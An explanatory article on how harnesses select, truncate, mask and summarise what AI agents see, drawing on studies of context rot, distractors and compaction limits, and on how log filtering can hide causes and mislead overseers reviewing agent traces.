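# How Curating What an AI Agent Sees Affects Its Errors and Its Oversight

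## What an agent sees and how it is curated

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it finishes a task. Companies sell agents that write and repair software, search the web and carry out research, often with little human attention between requests. All the text the model receives at a given step is called its context. Only the context and what the model learned in training can influence the action it chooses. The context window is the maximum size of the context, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

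An agent's environment usually contains more text than fits in its context window, or more than its owner wants to pay to process, so something has to select what the agent sees. Curation is any selection, shortening or rewriting of what reaches the context, whether by a fixed rule, another model or the agent itself. It can remove material that would have misled the agent, but it can also remove the log line needed to explain a failure, the rule the agent was supposed to follow, or the evidence an overseer needs. An overseer is a person or model that checks the agent's work and can correct or stop it.

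### One pass through the loop

The harness is the software that runs the loop. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a source-code study of eleven agent systems, defines it as everything in an agent except the model. The harness assembles the context, passes it to the model, carries out the action specified in the model's output and appends the result.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a small repair job in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to fix a TypeError, an error caused by applying an operation to the wrong kind of data, in a file called main.py. The context starts with this request, descriptions of the available tools, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions sent with every call. The model issues a command to print the file, and the harness runs it and appends the file's contents to the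 context. The model then locates the fault on line 42 and requests a patch, which the harness applies before appending a confirmation. Next, the model issues a command to run the tests. Their long output pushes the context past the size at which Codex starts cutting it. The agent's next step depends on whether the cut keeps the user's request, the decision about line 42 or the details of the failing tests.

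Observations are what the environment returns after an action, such as file contents, confirmations and test output, and they tend to fill the context. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) divides each turn of an agent into reasoning, action and observation. In its preliminary runs of SWE-agent, a research agent that repairs software, observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed production usage records from GitHub Copilot's coding agent and attributed 48% of input tokens to conversation history, 28% to messages about tool calls and 14% to the system prompt. The median call had 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens. Because the two papers use different categories, the Copilot figures neither confirm nor contradict the 84%, but in both papers the agent's own past takes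 up most of the space, rather than its instructions.

An agent's context grows steadily as it works. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from developers who used Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. When the context grew from one step to the next, it grew by an average of about 1,700 tokens in Claude Code and 1,800 in Codex, so a hundred such steps would add roughly 180,000 tokens. Context can also grow faster when a build fails. In the Copilot data, a successful build returned a median of about 60 tokens, and a failed one often returned seven or eight times as many because compilers print long diagnostics. Test runs showed the opposite pattern. A failed build therefore adds to the pressure to cut context at the same time as it supplies diagnostic evidence.

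### Where selection happens

Some information is left out before the agent receives anything. Programs write logs at a chosen level of detail, and one set to record only errors omits the routine messages that came before them. Tools cap the output of a command, and search functions return only the first matches, up to a set limit. Another query can find the matches beyond that limit, but log messages that were never written cannot be recovered.

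The harness selects from material that has already arrived. It can truncate the history by dropping the oldest messages. It can mask old observations, replacing each with a short placeholder while keeping the agent's reasoning and actions. It can also compact the accumulated history, replacing it with something shorter, usually a summary that a model writes. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) identifies summarisation as the current default in production harnesses, and Barbaste and colleagues found summarisation triggered by a size threshold in seven of their eleven systems. By contrast, Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of roughly a hundred lines of code, lets its history grow without limit.

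Context is also curated in a third place, the boundary between two agents. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a main agent that hands a search to sub-agents, each with its own context. A sub-agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Unlike an agent whose own context is compacted, the main agent never saw the underlying material. This matters for error because none of its earlier reasoning reflects that material.

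Finally, the agent can choose what to read. According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses the commands "head" and "tail", which print the first or last lines of a file, to work on large bodies of data without loading them in full. This saves a lot of space, but the agent has to choose lines before reading them, so it must judge from file names, sizes and timestamps where the useful ones are likely to be.

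### How, when and how much

*Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes any policy for compressing an agent's history as a combination of three choices: how to compress (the primitive), when to compress (the trigger) and how much to remove (the depth). Products bundle these choices, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a change in an agent's success. Separating them made possible the experiments described in a later section.

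The trigger can be a threshold, so that compression starts when the history exceeds a given size, or it can fire at every step regardless of size. Depth has an exact definition:

D = 1 − (target tokens / current tokens)

Both quantities refer to the compressible part of the context, meaning the model's messages and the tool results. The system prompt and the task instruction stay word for word. If the compressible part holds 20,000 tokens and the policy aims for 6,000, the depth is D = 1 − 6,000/20,000 = 0.7. If the protected instructions take another 5,000 tokens, the whole prompt shrinks from 25,000 to 11,000 tokens, a reduction of 56%. Anyone who compares figures across studies therefore has to check whether they refer to the compressible part or the whole prompt.

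How soon the next cut comes depends on both the trigger threshold and the depth of the last cut. With a threshold of 20,000 tokens and growth of 1,800 tokens per step, a cut of depth 0.7 leaves room for about eight more steps, and a cut of depth 0.3 for about three. Shallower cuts remove less each time but happen more often.

Satish and colleagues place three deployed systems on this scale. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, by default replaces the older half of its log with a summary after 80 events, a depth of 0.5. Google's Gemini CLI compacts its history when it fills half the window and keeps the latest 30%, a depth of 0.7. Claude Code waits until the context is nearly full and then summarises the entire history, so its depth approaches 1, although Barbaste and colleagues add that it then reloads up to five files.

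The choice of primitive determines which kind of information survives:

| Method | What stays in the context | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Recent messages, word for word | Everything earlier, including its own decisions |
| Masking | Reasoning, actions and recent observations | The text of older observations |
| Full summary | A short account that can draw on the whole history | Exact wording, and any detail that the summariser left out or altered |
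| Partial summary | Recent messages word for word, plus a summary of older ones | Exact wording and detail from the older part |
| Sub-agent report | The sub-agent's conclusions | The material behind them, which never entered the main agent's context |

In the version of masking that Lindenbauer and colleagues define, an agent about to take turn t sees the observation from turn i in full if i ≥ t − M, and otherwise sees a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." With M = 10, an agent at turn 30 sees the observations from turns 20 to 29 and placeholders for turns 1 to 19. Its earlier commands remain, so it can tell what it once looked at and can rerun a command to recover the output, provided that the files have not changed. Anthropic's *Context editing*, a documentation page, describes a default that clears only the results of tool calls and an option that also clears the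 calls, which removes this record. An example in LangChain's *Class ClearToolUsesEdit*, a reference page for a library for building agents, starts clearing at 100,000 tokens, keeps the three latest results and exempts any tool that the developer names. Masking slows the growth of the context but does not stop it, because reasoning and actions continue to accumulate.

Summaries limit how much the context grows, but they can lose information. Each new summary incorporates the previous one, so a fact from the start of a long session lasts only if every rewrite keeps it. Satish and colleagues tested a structured summary with five fixed headings: the task, files modified, files examined, exact commands and results, and the current state. Such a template protects information that falls under a heading, but the summariser must judge what else to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need.

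Tirmazi and colleagues model that last difficulty mathematically. In their model, a condenser reduces the agent's history to a message of at most B bits. A question arrives only afterwards, and an interpreter must answer it from the message alone. Computer scientists have long studied the same situation as one-way communication, in which Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question about it, and Alice may send Bob a single message without knowing his question. They prove that the two problems are equivalent. For any set of possible questions and any tolerated rate of error, the smallest sufficient B equals the length of the shortest message that would let Bob answer within that error rate. Better prompts for the summariser cannot beat that limit. They also prove that, for one family of questions, a method that only selects items to keep needs more space than one that writes a new message,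 by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Actual summarisers can fall far short of the limit. In a test by the same authors, Anthropic's compaction service shortened a context containing 15,000 items, after being told that the only questions would be whether a given item had been on the list. The answers afterwards were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this kind of question, made far fewer errors in the same space, and a control experiment showed that the errors came from information lost during compaction. The test is harsh, since few agents need to remember 15,000 arbitrary items. But agents do handle long lists of file names, identifiers and test results, and prose is a poor way to store them.

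### How common it is

The Copilot records give the best measure of scale. They cover 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users in the first week of June 2026. Compaction occurred in 7.8% of sessions, but those sessions accounted for 44.2% of all tokens because long sessions are the ones that fill the window. The 44.2% includes tokens that the model processed before the first compaction, so it overstates the share of work that agents do from a summary. The median compaction removed 72.8% of the prompt, and half of all compactions removed between 58% and 81%. Liu and colleagues had access to token counts but not the text, so they could not tell what the compactions removed.

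Zhu and colleagues, with a much smaller group of 43 developers, inferred compaction from sudden drops of at least 64,000 tokens and found it in 9.7% of sessions (18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude Code). 86% of these drops came in the middle of the agent's own loop rather than just after a user message, so the developer seldom had a natural opportunity to check what had been removed. Both studies count only large reductions by the harness. They leave out quiet logs, capped searches and an agent's own use of "tail", so curation in the broad sense must be much more common than these percentages.

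### Two kinds of error

A distraction error is one the agent makes because of material it saw but did not need. For example, the test run on main.py might print forty warnings about outdated functions along with the one failure, and the agent might start replacing those functions. An omission error is one the agent makes because something it needed was not in its view. If compaction keeps the decision to patch line 42 but drops the test output, the agent may see no sign of a remaining failure and report the job as finished.

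Each definition implies a test. An error is a distraction error if it disappears when the agent is rerun without the suspect material, and an omission error if it disappears when the agent is rerun with the missing material restored. Because agents vary from run to run, a single rerun proves little, so researchers compare error rates over many runs, usually against full context, the condition in which nothing is removed. This comparison can reveal omissions caused by the harness, but not omissions of information that was never recorded, such as a log message the program never wrote.

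Real cases can be harder to classify. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) describes an episode from Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model played the 1996 game *Pokémon Red*. In that game, the player must give lemonade to a thirsty guard who blocks the way. In the 2004 remake the guard wants tea, and the model spent many hours looking for tea that the older game does not contain. Breunig classes this as context poisoning, in which a false item enters the context and the model keeps returning to it. The episode only partly fits the definition of a distraction error, since the idea of tea presumably came from training and the context just made it persist.

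### Three views of one run

Curation also means that what happened, what the agent saw and what the overseer sees can differ. Suppose a deployment script prints 5,000 lines. At turn 12 the agent asks for the last fifty, and under the masking rule above, with M = 10, a placeholder replaces them from turn 23 onwards. At turn 30 the agent makes a decision that a warning in those fifty lines should have ruled out. An overseer finds the full warning in the trace, the stored record of the run, and concludes that the agent ignored it, but the placeholder had replaced it seven turns earlier. The cause of the trouble may also lie in the other 4,950 lines, which neither the agent nor the overseer has read.

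This gap between trace and context is built into current systems. According to the documentation for Agno, another library for building agents, Anthropic's servers clear old results before a request reaches the model, but these edits don't affect the session history in Agno's database. Tirmazi and colleagues note that agents often store the full transcript and work from the compacted version. The overseer's record can also show less than the agent saw. According to Zhu and colleagues, the session logs of Claude Code and Codex keep tool calls and results as raw text but encrypt the model's reasoning.

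To reconstruct what an agent had in its context at a given step, an overseer needs a record of what was cut as well as the material itself. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenHands logs every condensation as an event, so a reviewer can replay the history of compression. Without such a record, the overseer can still establish that the agent broke the deployment, but cannot tell whether it disregarded a warning, because even a complete transcript does not show whether the warning was still in the agent's context at turn 30.

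## Distraction: why more information can harm a limited reader

Extra information can cause distraction errors in language models, even though there is a proof that a rational agent should never prefer to see less. The proof holds only under certain conditions, and language models break several of them. It relies on the fact that a rational reader can disregard useless information and act as before, so reading it does no harm and may help. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard version in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

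### Why free information should not hurt

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof in a few lines. A decision maker must choose one of several acts A_j without knowing which state of the world K_i is the true one. Pr(K_i) is the probability of a state, and U(A_j, K_i) is the value of an act in that state. If she acts at once, the best she can expect is

max_j Σ_i Pr(K_i) U(A_j, K_i)

If she first runs an experiment with possible results e_k, she can expect

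Σ_k max_j Σ_i Pr(e_k | K_i) Pr(K_i) U(A_j, K_i)

In the second expression she picks the best act separately for each result. That is never worse than picking one act for all results, since she could still pick the same act every time.

Suppose an agent must choose which of two files to patch, and it succeeds only if it picks the faulty one. The fault is in file A with probability 0.6 and in file B with probability 0.4, so patching A without further checks succeeds 60% of the time. A test that takes negligible effort and identifies the faulty file 80% of the time raises the success rate to 80%, because the agent should patch whichever file the test indicates. A test that is right only 55% of the time doesn't change the agent's choice. Even when the test points to B, the fault is still more likely to be in A (0.27 against 0.22), so a rational agent patches A regardless and still succeeds 60%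 of the time.

The result assumes that getting the information takes no time, money or anything else the reader values. The reader must update correctly, which for Good means by Bayes's theorem, and then choose the act with the highest expected value. The reader must also be able to ignore useless information, as the agent does with the weak test. Skyrms points out that the proof also assumes that looking does not change the situation. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses up the match.

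Philosophers have found exceptions to the theorem even for ideal reasoners, though these have little to do with long logs. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, which counts an act as good partly because it is a sign that things are already good. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs under existing theories of how such people should decide.

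Good's result concerns one reader facing one decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition that covers all decisions. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if every level of risk attainable with B is also attainable with A, whatever the losses. By his theorem, this holds exactly when someone could produce B from A by adding noise or discarding details, which is called garbling. A filtered log is a garbled copy of the raw log, so for an ideal reader the raw log is at least as good for every decision. But the ordering is only partial. A filter that keeps the error messages and one that keeps the last fifty lines will usually be incomparable, because neither output can be derived from the other and each is better for some decisions.

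### Why a filter can help anyway

The data-processing inequality makes the same point about quantity of information. Let C be the cause of a failure, L the raw log and F a filtered log made from L alone. Then

I(C; F) ≤ I(C; L)

where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which reading a log reduces uncertainty about the cause. If four causes are equally likely and the raw log settles which one occurred, it carries two bits about the cause. A filtered version that narrows the field to two carries one. The inequality also binds a summariser with a great deal of general knowledge. To add information about this particular failure, the summariser would have to look somewhere else, for instance in another file.

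So if an agent does better with a filtered log, the explanation must lie in the agent. Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computation could extract, which is more than real readers can. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces it with usable information, which is defined relative to a set V of predictors. The usable information in X about Y is how much the best predictor in V reduces its average error, measured as log loss, when it receives X. An encrypted message contains all the information in the plaintext, but little of it is usable without the key, so decrypting the message creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that transforming an input often makes it more informative by this measure. A good filter can likewise increase the information that a language model is able to use.

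This theory has its own version of Good's third premise, called "optional ignorance", which requires V to include predictors that ignore the input. Usable information then cannot be negative on average, because the best predictor in V does at least as well as one that ignores X. It can be negative for individual examples, which according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) means that the model performs better by ignoring the input. An agent in use has an even weaker guarantee, because it runs on one fixed model rather than the best member of a set. If that model always follows the weak test in the example above, it patches the right file 55% of the time, and it would have done better without the test.

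### The cost of length

Context rot is the decline in a model's performance as its input grows. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) documented it in 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma sells retrieval software, which gives it a commercial interest in the finding, but it published its code and kept its tasks simple. Most of the tasks extend the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the experimenter hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text and asks the model a question about it. Chroma kept the needle and the question fixed and varied the amount of surrounding text, testing eight lengths and eleven needle positions.

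Performance fell with length in every experiment. It fell faster when the question's wording was less similar to the needle's, although the stronger models answered the same questions well in short texts. This matters for agents, which seldom know the exact words of the line they need. Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories, giving them either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the model families did markedly better with the short version, even when the models could reason at length before answering. However, the short versions came from human labels of the relevant passages, so the gap reflects the gain from perfect curation, which no real filter is guaranteed to match.

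Long texts also contain more that could mislead, so these results do not isolate the effect of length. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate it in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence followed by a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the two. The problems came from standard tests of arithmetic (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). They also created a task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them. In a separate run, they checked that the model could still find the evidence and the question by asking it to recite both word for word.

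With essays as the inserted text, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than without the essays. When Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces, Llama and Mistral-7B, another small open model, still performed at least 7% worse on every task. When they moved the evidence next to the question, with the spaces before both, performance still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

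In another test, Du and colleagues masked the inserted tokens so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which were still separated by a gap in position numbering. With a gap of 30,000, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% at adding variables and from 86.1% to 66.5% on GSM8K. The model had no visible text to distract it, so its computation depends on distance itself. Du and colleagues connect this with earlier work that attributes the problem to a bias in the positions used during training. If that is right, longer training examples should reduce the effect. The masked test may also exaggerate the effect, since models are rarely trained on text with such gaps. On HumanEval, Llama lost 50 points with masking and only 19.4% with spaces.

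Larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval, 1 on MMLU and none at adding variables, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The only large loss was on MMLU, where a Claude model fell 67.6 points to 14.6%. That is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so weaker reasoning was probably not the cause. The model may, for example, have given answers in a format that the scoring did not accept.

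These results undermine the assumption in Good's theorem that reading information has no drawback in itself. Even blank text, which a person could get past in a moment, made these models less accurate.

Du and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model copied out the relevant evidence and then solved the problem in a fresh prompt that contained only the copy. With 26,250 tokens of essays, Mistral's score on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. On a question-answering test with 32,000 tokens of documents, GPT-4o's score rose from 68.4% to 72.4%. The new prompts held nothing that the old ones lacked, so the improvement shows that processing can create usable information. The remedy works only if the copy is complete, because any evidence the model fails to copy is unavailable when it solves the problem, which turns a distraction error into an omission error.

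### The cost of misleading text

A distractor is any text in the context that is irrelevant or misleading for the task. Some distractors do far more harm than others. In one test, Chroma hid a sentence about a classmate's advice to write every week in a longer text for models to find. It also wrote four similar sentences as distractors, such as advice from a professor and advice the narrator no longer believed in. Adding one distractor lowered performance, adding all four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the text. The harm also varied among the four, and in one setting two of them appeared most often in the wrong answers.

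Model families also failed in different ways. Claude models tended to report that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. On one chat-history question, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates it needed, although the dates were there. An overseer can notice an abstention and look into it, but nothing in a confident answer shows that it came from the wrong sentence.

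Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how the damage depends on the proportion of misleading material. They gave models a question, one passage containing the answer, and enough other passages to fill a context of fixed length. Hard distractors were Wikipedia passages on the topic of the question that did not contain the answer. Gao and colleagues filled the rest of the space either with a repeated sentence about grass and sky or with random Wikipedia passages. Because the total length stayed the same, any change in accuracy came from the content. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens with the repeated sentence as filler, on four sets of questions:

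| Share of hard distractors | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 70.0% |
| 1% | 85.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 60.0% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 89.5% | 84.0% | 51.0% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 62.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 48.0% |

Gao and colleagues measure how early the damage comes by dividing the loss between 0% and 10% by the loss between 0% and 100%. If every distractor did equal harm, the ratio would be 0.1. For Natural Questions it is (87.0 − 72.5)/(87.0 − 62.0) = 0.58. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, all the damage came in the first tenth. Each score rests on 200 questions, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but the drops behind this pattern are much larger.

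The paper's title overstates its finding a little. An agent with a short history and a few misleading search results is in much less danger than the title suggests. The passages were 100 to 150 tokens long, so a tenth of the context is roughly a hundred misleading passages. Ten of them (the 1% row) lowered the score by ten points on HotpotQA and by almost nothing on PopQA. In a context of 4,000 tokens, a 10% share of hard distractors did not lower Llama's score on Natural Questions (89.0% without them and 89.5% with them).

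Gao and colleagues explain the curve by the way attention works. For each new token, a model gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, in proportion to the exponential of the score. For N distractor passages of the same length as the passage with the answer, and leaving aside the question and instructions, their formula for the share of attention on the right passage becomes

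attention = 1 / (1 + N[(1 − p)e^(−Δe) + p·e^(−Δh)])

Here p is the share of hard distractors, and Δe and Δh are the margins by which the right passage outscores filler and hard distractors. The paper's example uses 100 distractors, with scores of 9 for the right passage, 8 for a hard distractor and 1 for filler, so Δe = 8 and Δh = 1. The right passage gets 97% of the attention when none of the distractors are hard, 21% when ten are and 3% when all 100 are, so most of the drop comes from the first ten.

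The researchers checked the assumption behind the formula in Llama-3.1-8B, in the small group of attention components that fetch information from the context. The two margins differed by 5.83 on average. Since e^5.83 is about 340, one token of a hard distractor competed for attention as strongly as 340 tokens of filler. At a share of 10%, hard distractors accounted for about 97% of the competition. Accuracy fell much less steeply than attention in the formula, so a model can evidently answer from a small share of attention. Artificially sharpening the attention weights lowered accuracy at every share of hard distractors.

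The premise that useless information can be ignored fails for a model of this kind, because the exponential is never zero and so every passage gets some weight. Large enough margins could bring that weight close to zero, and the formula does not limit them, but in the model that Gao and colleagues measured, the margin over hard distractors was only 2 to 3.

Attempts to improve accuracy by filtering out misleading passages have had discouraging results. Gao and colleagues shortened contexts of 131,000 tokens in steps. In the first series, 80% of the distractors were hard, and the researchers removed only hard ones. In the second, 80% were random passages, and they removed only those. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series, so the gain came from shortening the context rather than from the choice of what to remove. The results diverged only at 27,000 tokens,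 when hard distractors made up 3% of the distractors in the first series and 97% in the second. In a further test, the researchers kept the proportion of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80% while they shortened the text, and the three accuracy curves largely overlapped.

A filter that removes half of the misleading material may therefore help little more than a random cut of the same size. But the experiment always kept the passage containing the answer. A random cut of an agent's history could remove something the agent needs, and the more it removes, the more likely this becomes. Gao and colleagues recommend that search tools favour precision (returning few irrelevant passages) over recall (missing few relevant ones), which reduces distraction but raises the risk of omission. They tested only question answering with open models, and an agent's own old commands and outputs may distract it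 in different ways than irrelevant encyclopedia passages do.

One of Chroma's findings fits none of these explanations. All 18 models did better when Chroma randomly shuffled the haystack's sentences than when it left them as coherent essays. One might have expected the opposite, since a needle interrupts the argument of a coherent text and so should stand out more. Shuffling is also a garbling in Blackwell's sense, because it requires only the original text and can't be reliably reversed, so it could not have helped an ideal reader. Chroma offers no mechanism for the result. It is a concern for agents because the logs and source code they read are highly ordered.

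### The effect of position

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and others, reported that the models of the time used information at the start and end of the context and neglected the middle. For a reader who updates correctly, a fact's position in the text should make no difference. The paper's finding became the standard explanation for failures with long inputs, and designers of agents still put important instructions first or last because of it.

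Position explains less now. Chroma tried eleven needle positions and found no notable difference. Position did matter in another of its tasks, where models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. They placed the different word correctly most often when it came near the beginning. Position cannot account for the losses that Du and colleagues found, because they put the evidence in the most favourable places, at the start or directly before the question. Gao and colleagues shuffled their passages to keep position from influencing the results.

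Position is the easiest of the three problems to fix, because a harness can move text without removing any of it. Reducing excessive length means removing some text. To fix the problem of misleading text, the harness has to remove nearly all of the misleading passages, which requires knowing in advance which ones they are.

### How much of this applies to newer models

All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and there are reasons to expect smaller effects on the frontier models of 2026. GPT-4o handled blank text far better than the small open models did. Larger size also helped within the Llama family. At 128,000 tokens on Natural Questions, a 10% share of hard distractors cut the score of Llama-3.2-1B from 55.5% to 29.0%, a loss of nearly half, while the eight-billion-parameter model lost about a sixth of its score.

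In a control run, Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked whether particular addresses were on the list. The model answered 98% of 200 questions correctly. It missed 4% of the listed addresses it was asked about and never claimed that an absent address was present. Many of the addresses had similar domains and paths, so the list contained many near matches. Length alone did little harm to this model, even at nearly four times the length at which Llama-3.1-8B struggled.

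But looking up an exact string is the easiest long-context task. The models Chroma tested had trouble when the wording did not match, and those Du and colleagues tested had trouble reasoning with what they had found. The control run tested neither difficulty. Length alone no longer stops a frontier model from finding an exact item among half a million tokens, but it is an open question how much newer models have reduced the harm from misleading passages or from reasoning over long inputs. Designers should therefore check that their agent's current model still has these problems before cutting context because of the 2025 figures.

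### What a bounded context must lose

No matter how robust models become, a compacted history loses some information simply because its size is limited. Tirmazi and colleagues proved that compaction is equivalent to one-way communication, which lets them calculate how much is lost.

Their example is an agent that scans a code repository and records which outside packages it depends on. After a compaction, the user asks whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. Since the list could name any package, including a single one, the summary has to settle for every possible package whether the repository uses it. It must therefore determine the whole set of dependencies. If there are N dependencies and each has an identifier of m bits, this takes at least

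N(m − log₂ N) bits

With 1,000 dependencies and 64-bit identifiers, a summary needs at least about 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for listing every identifier, so summarising can save at most about a sixth. Allowing a few errors doesn't help much either. A Bloom filter takes less space but sometimes matches an item that isn't in it. A longer list of flawed packages creates more chances for these false alarms, so the filter has to grow to keep them rare.

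The bound applies to every possible reader of the summary, because no amount of computation can recover information the summary does not contain. It assumes that any question may be asked, so a designer who knows which questions are likely can manage with less space. It covers a single compaction, and later compactions can only lose more information. The formal equivalence does not cover a questioner who reads the summary before choosing what to ask, as a suspicious overseer might. Such a questioner can only make the summariser's task harder, because they could still ignore the summary when choosing.

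The matching upper limits are less reassuring, because they show only that some method reaches the minimum, not that a language model does. In the compaction test with the 15,000 addresses, the summaries came to about 14,000 bits, slightly less than one bit per address. At that size, the theoretical minimum error rate is about 26%, and a Bloom filter would get about a third of the questions wrong. Opus 4.8 did no better than guessing, because its summaries described the list only in general terms, naming common sites and typical patterns of fraudulent addresses. Compacting the context did far more harm on this task than its length did.

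## Causal context: what filtering a log can hide

The summaries in the compaction test lost items from a list of equally important items, but in a log some lines matter much more than others. When software fails, hundreds of lines may record the failure while only one or two show its cause, so a filter can keep nearly all of these lines and still drop the cause.

The causal context of an event consists of the events and conditions that explain why it happened. Suppose an online shop's checkout service starts to time out at 14:07. At 14:02, an operator had cut the number of database connections the service may open from 200 to 20, and the service logged the change as a routine INFO message. The change is part of the causal context because the timeouts would not have happened without it. So is the heavy afternoon traffic, because 20 connections would have been enough at night. The hundreds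 of timeout messages after 14:07 are symptoms of the problem and don't explain it.

### Relevance, recency and severity

No filter can recognise a cause from a single log line, so filters select lines by properties that are easier to check. One is relevance, which usually means similarity to a query. An agent that searches the log for "timeout" will find all the timeouts but miss the line "connection limit set to 20", even if that limit caused them.

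Keeping only the most recent lines of a log fails when there are many symptoms, because the last 200 lines may contain only symptoms. Favouring the earliest sign of trouble is also risky. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tested a diagnostic procedure that told a model to favour the anomaly that began first. When they deleted that instruction, the model solved a net eight more cases, though they do not treat the gain as statistically established.

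Severity is the label (DEBUG, INFO, WARN or ERROR) that a programmer gives a log message when writing the code. It reflects how serious the programmer expected the event to be for one component, long before any incident. An operator's change to a setting is normal, so it gets INFO even if it later causes an incident. ERROR labels can also mislead. According to *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026), the logs of failing tests contain ERROR lines about problems from which the program later recovered, and these lines confuse both developers and language models.

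Root-cause analysis, the work of tracing a failure back to the fault that started it, offers a way to measure part of the causal context. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fault-propagation path, the route a fault takes from the faulty service through the services that depend on it to the visible symptom. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) calls for labels that also record the evidence for each step, since an agent can otherwise name the right component through "keyword luck". The path is narrower than the causal context defined above because it leaves out background conditions such as heavy traffic.

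### What common filters remove

A filter that keeps only ERROR lines would keep the shop's timeouts and drop the change to the connection limit. Deduplication, which collapses repeated messages into one, can hide a change in how often a message occurs. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) prepared logs for language models by keeping ERROR messages, rare types of message, and the first occurrence of each frequent type. The rule about rare messages would probably save the line about the connection limit. But suppose the checkout service had logged three timeouts an hour all morning and 400 after 14:07. The reduced log would show one timeout, from the morning. An agent could not see that the rate had jumped, and it might rule out the change at 14:02 because the only timeout in the log came before it.

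Sampling also removes information about the order of events. A system that stores one measurement per minute cannot show which of two events in the same minute came first. Gopal and Krishnan point out that at this resolution Granger causality, a standard statistical test for causes, treats fast effects as simultaneous with their causes.

Some filters compare the log with one from a normal run, which comes closer to selecting causes. *LogSage* (2025) describes a filter for build logs that combines error keywords, the end of the log and the lines that differ from recent successful runs, and it ranks the comparison as the most important. Google's researchers plan to drop messages that also appear when the test passes. In the shop, comparing the log with the previous day's would pick out the line about the connection limit, whatever its severity. However, the method needs a stored record of normal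 behaviour and can't find a cause that was already present when nothing failed.

### A worked incident

Suppose an agent has to diagnose the timeouts, and the cause must be either a configuration change or a database fault. Based on past incidents, the probability is 0.30 for a configuration change and 0.70 for a database fault. Both causes are equally likely to produce timeouts, so seeing timeouts doesn't change these probabilities. An INFO line recording a configuration change appears in 95% of the incidents caused by such a change. It also appears in 5% of the incidents caused by a database fault, because operators sometimes change settings for unrelated reasons.

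If the agent sees the line, Bayes's theorem gives

P(change | line) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.320 ≈ 0.89

Now suppose a filter has removed all INFO lines and the agent knows this. The line would be missing whichever explanation was true, so its absence carries no information and the probability stays at 0.30.

If the agent believes that the log is complete, it treats the missing line as evidence that nobody changed a setting:

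P(change | no line) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.015 / 0.680 ≈ 0.02

In both filtered cases the agent would judge the database the more likely cause, so the harm comes from its confidence. Suppose checking the history of configuration changes takes five minutes and settles the matter, while an unnecessary database repair wastes an hour. An agent that knows about the filter puts the probability that an operator caused the timeout at 0.30. It expects to lose 18 minutes on average if it skips the check, so it checks. An agent that doesn't know about the filter puts the probability at 0.02 and expects to lose little more than a minute, so it goes straight to the repair. It still loses 18 minutes on average, because the filter did not change how often operators cause timeouts.

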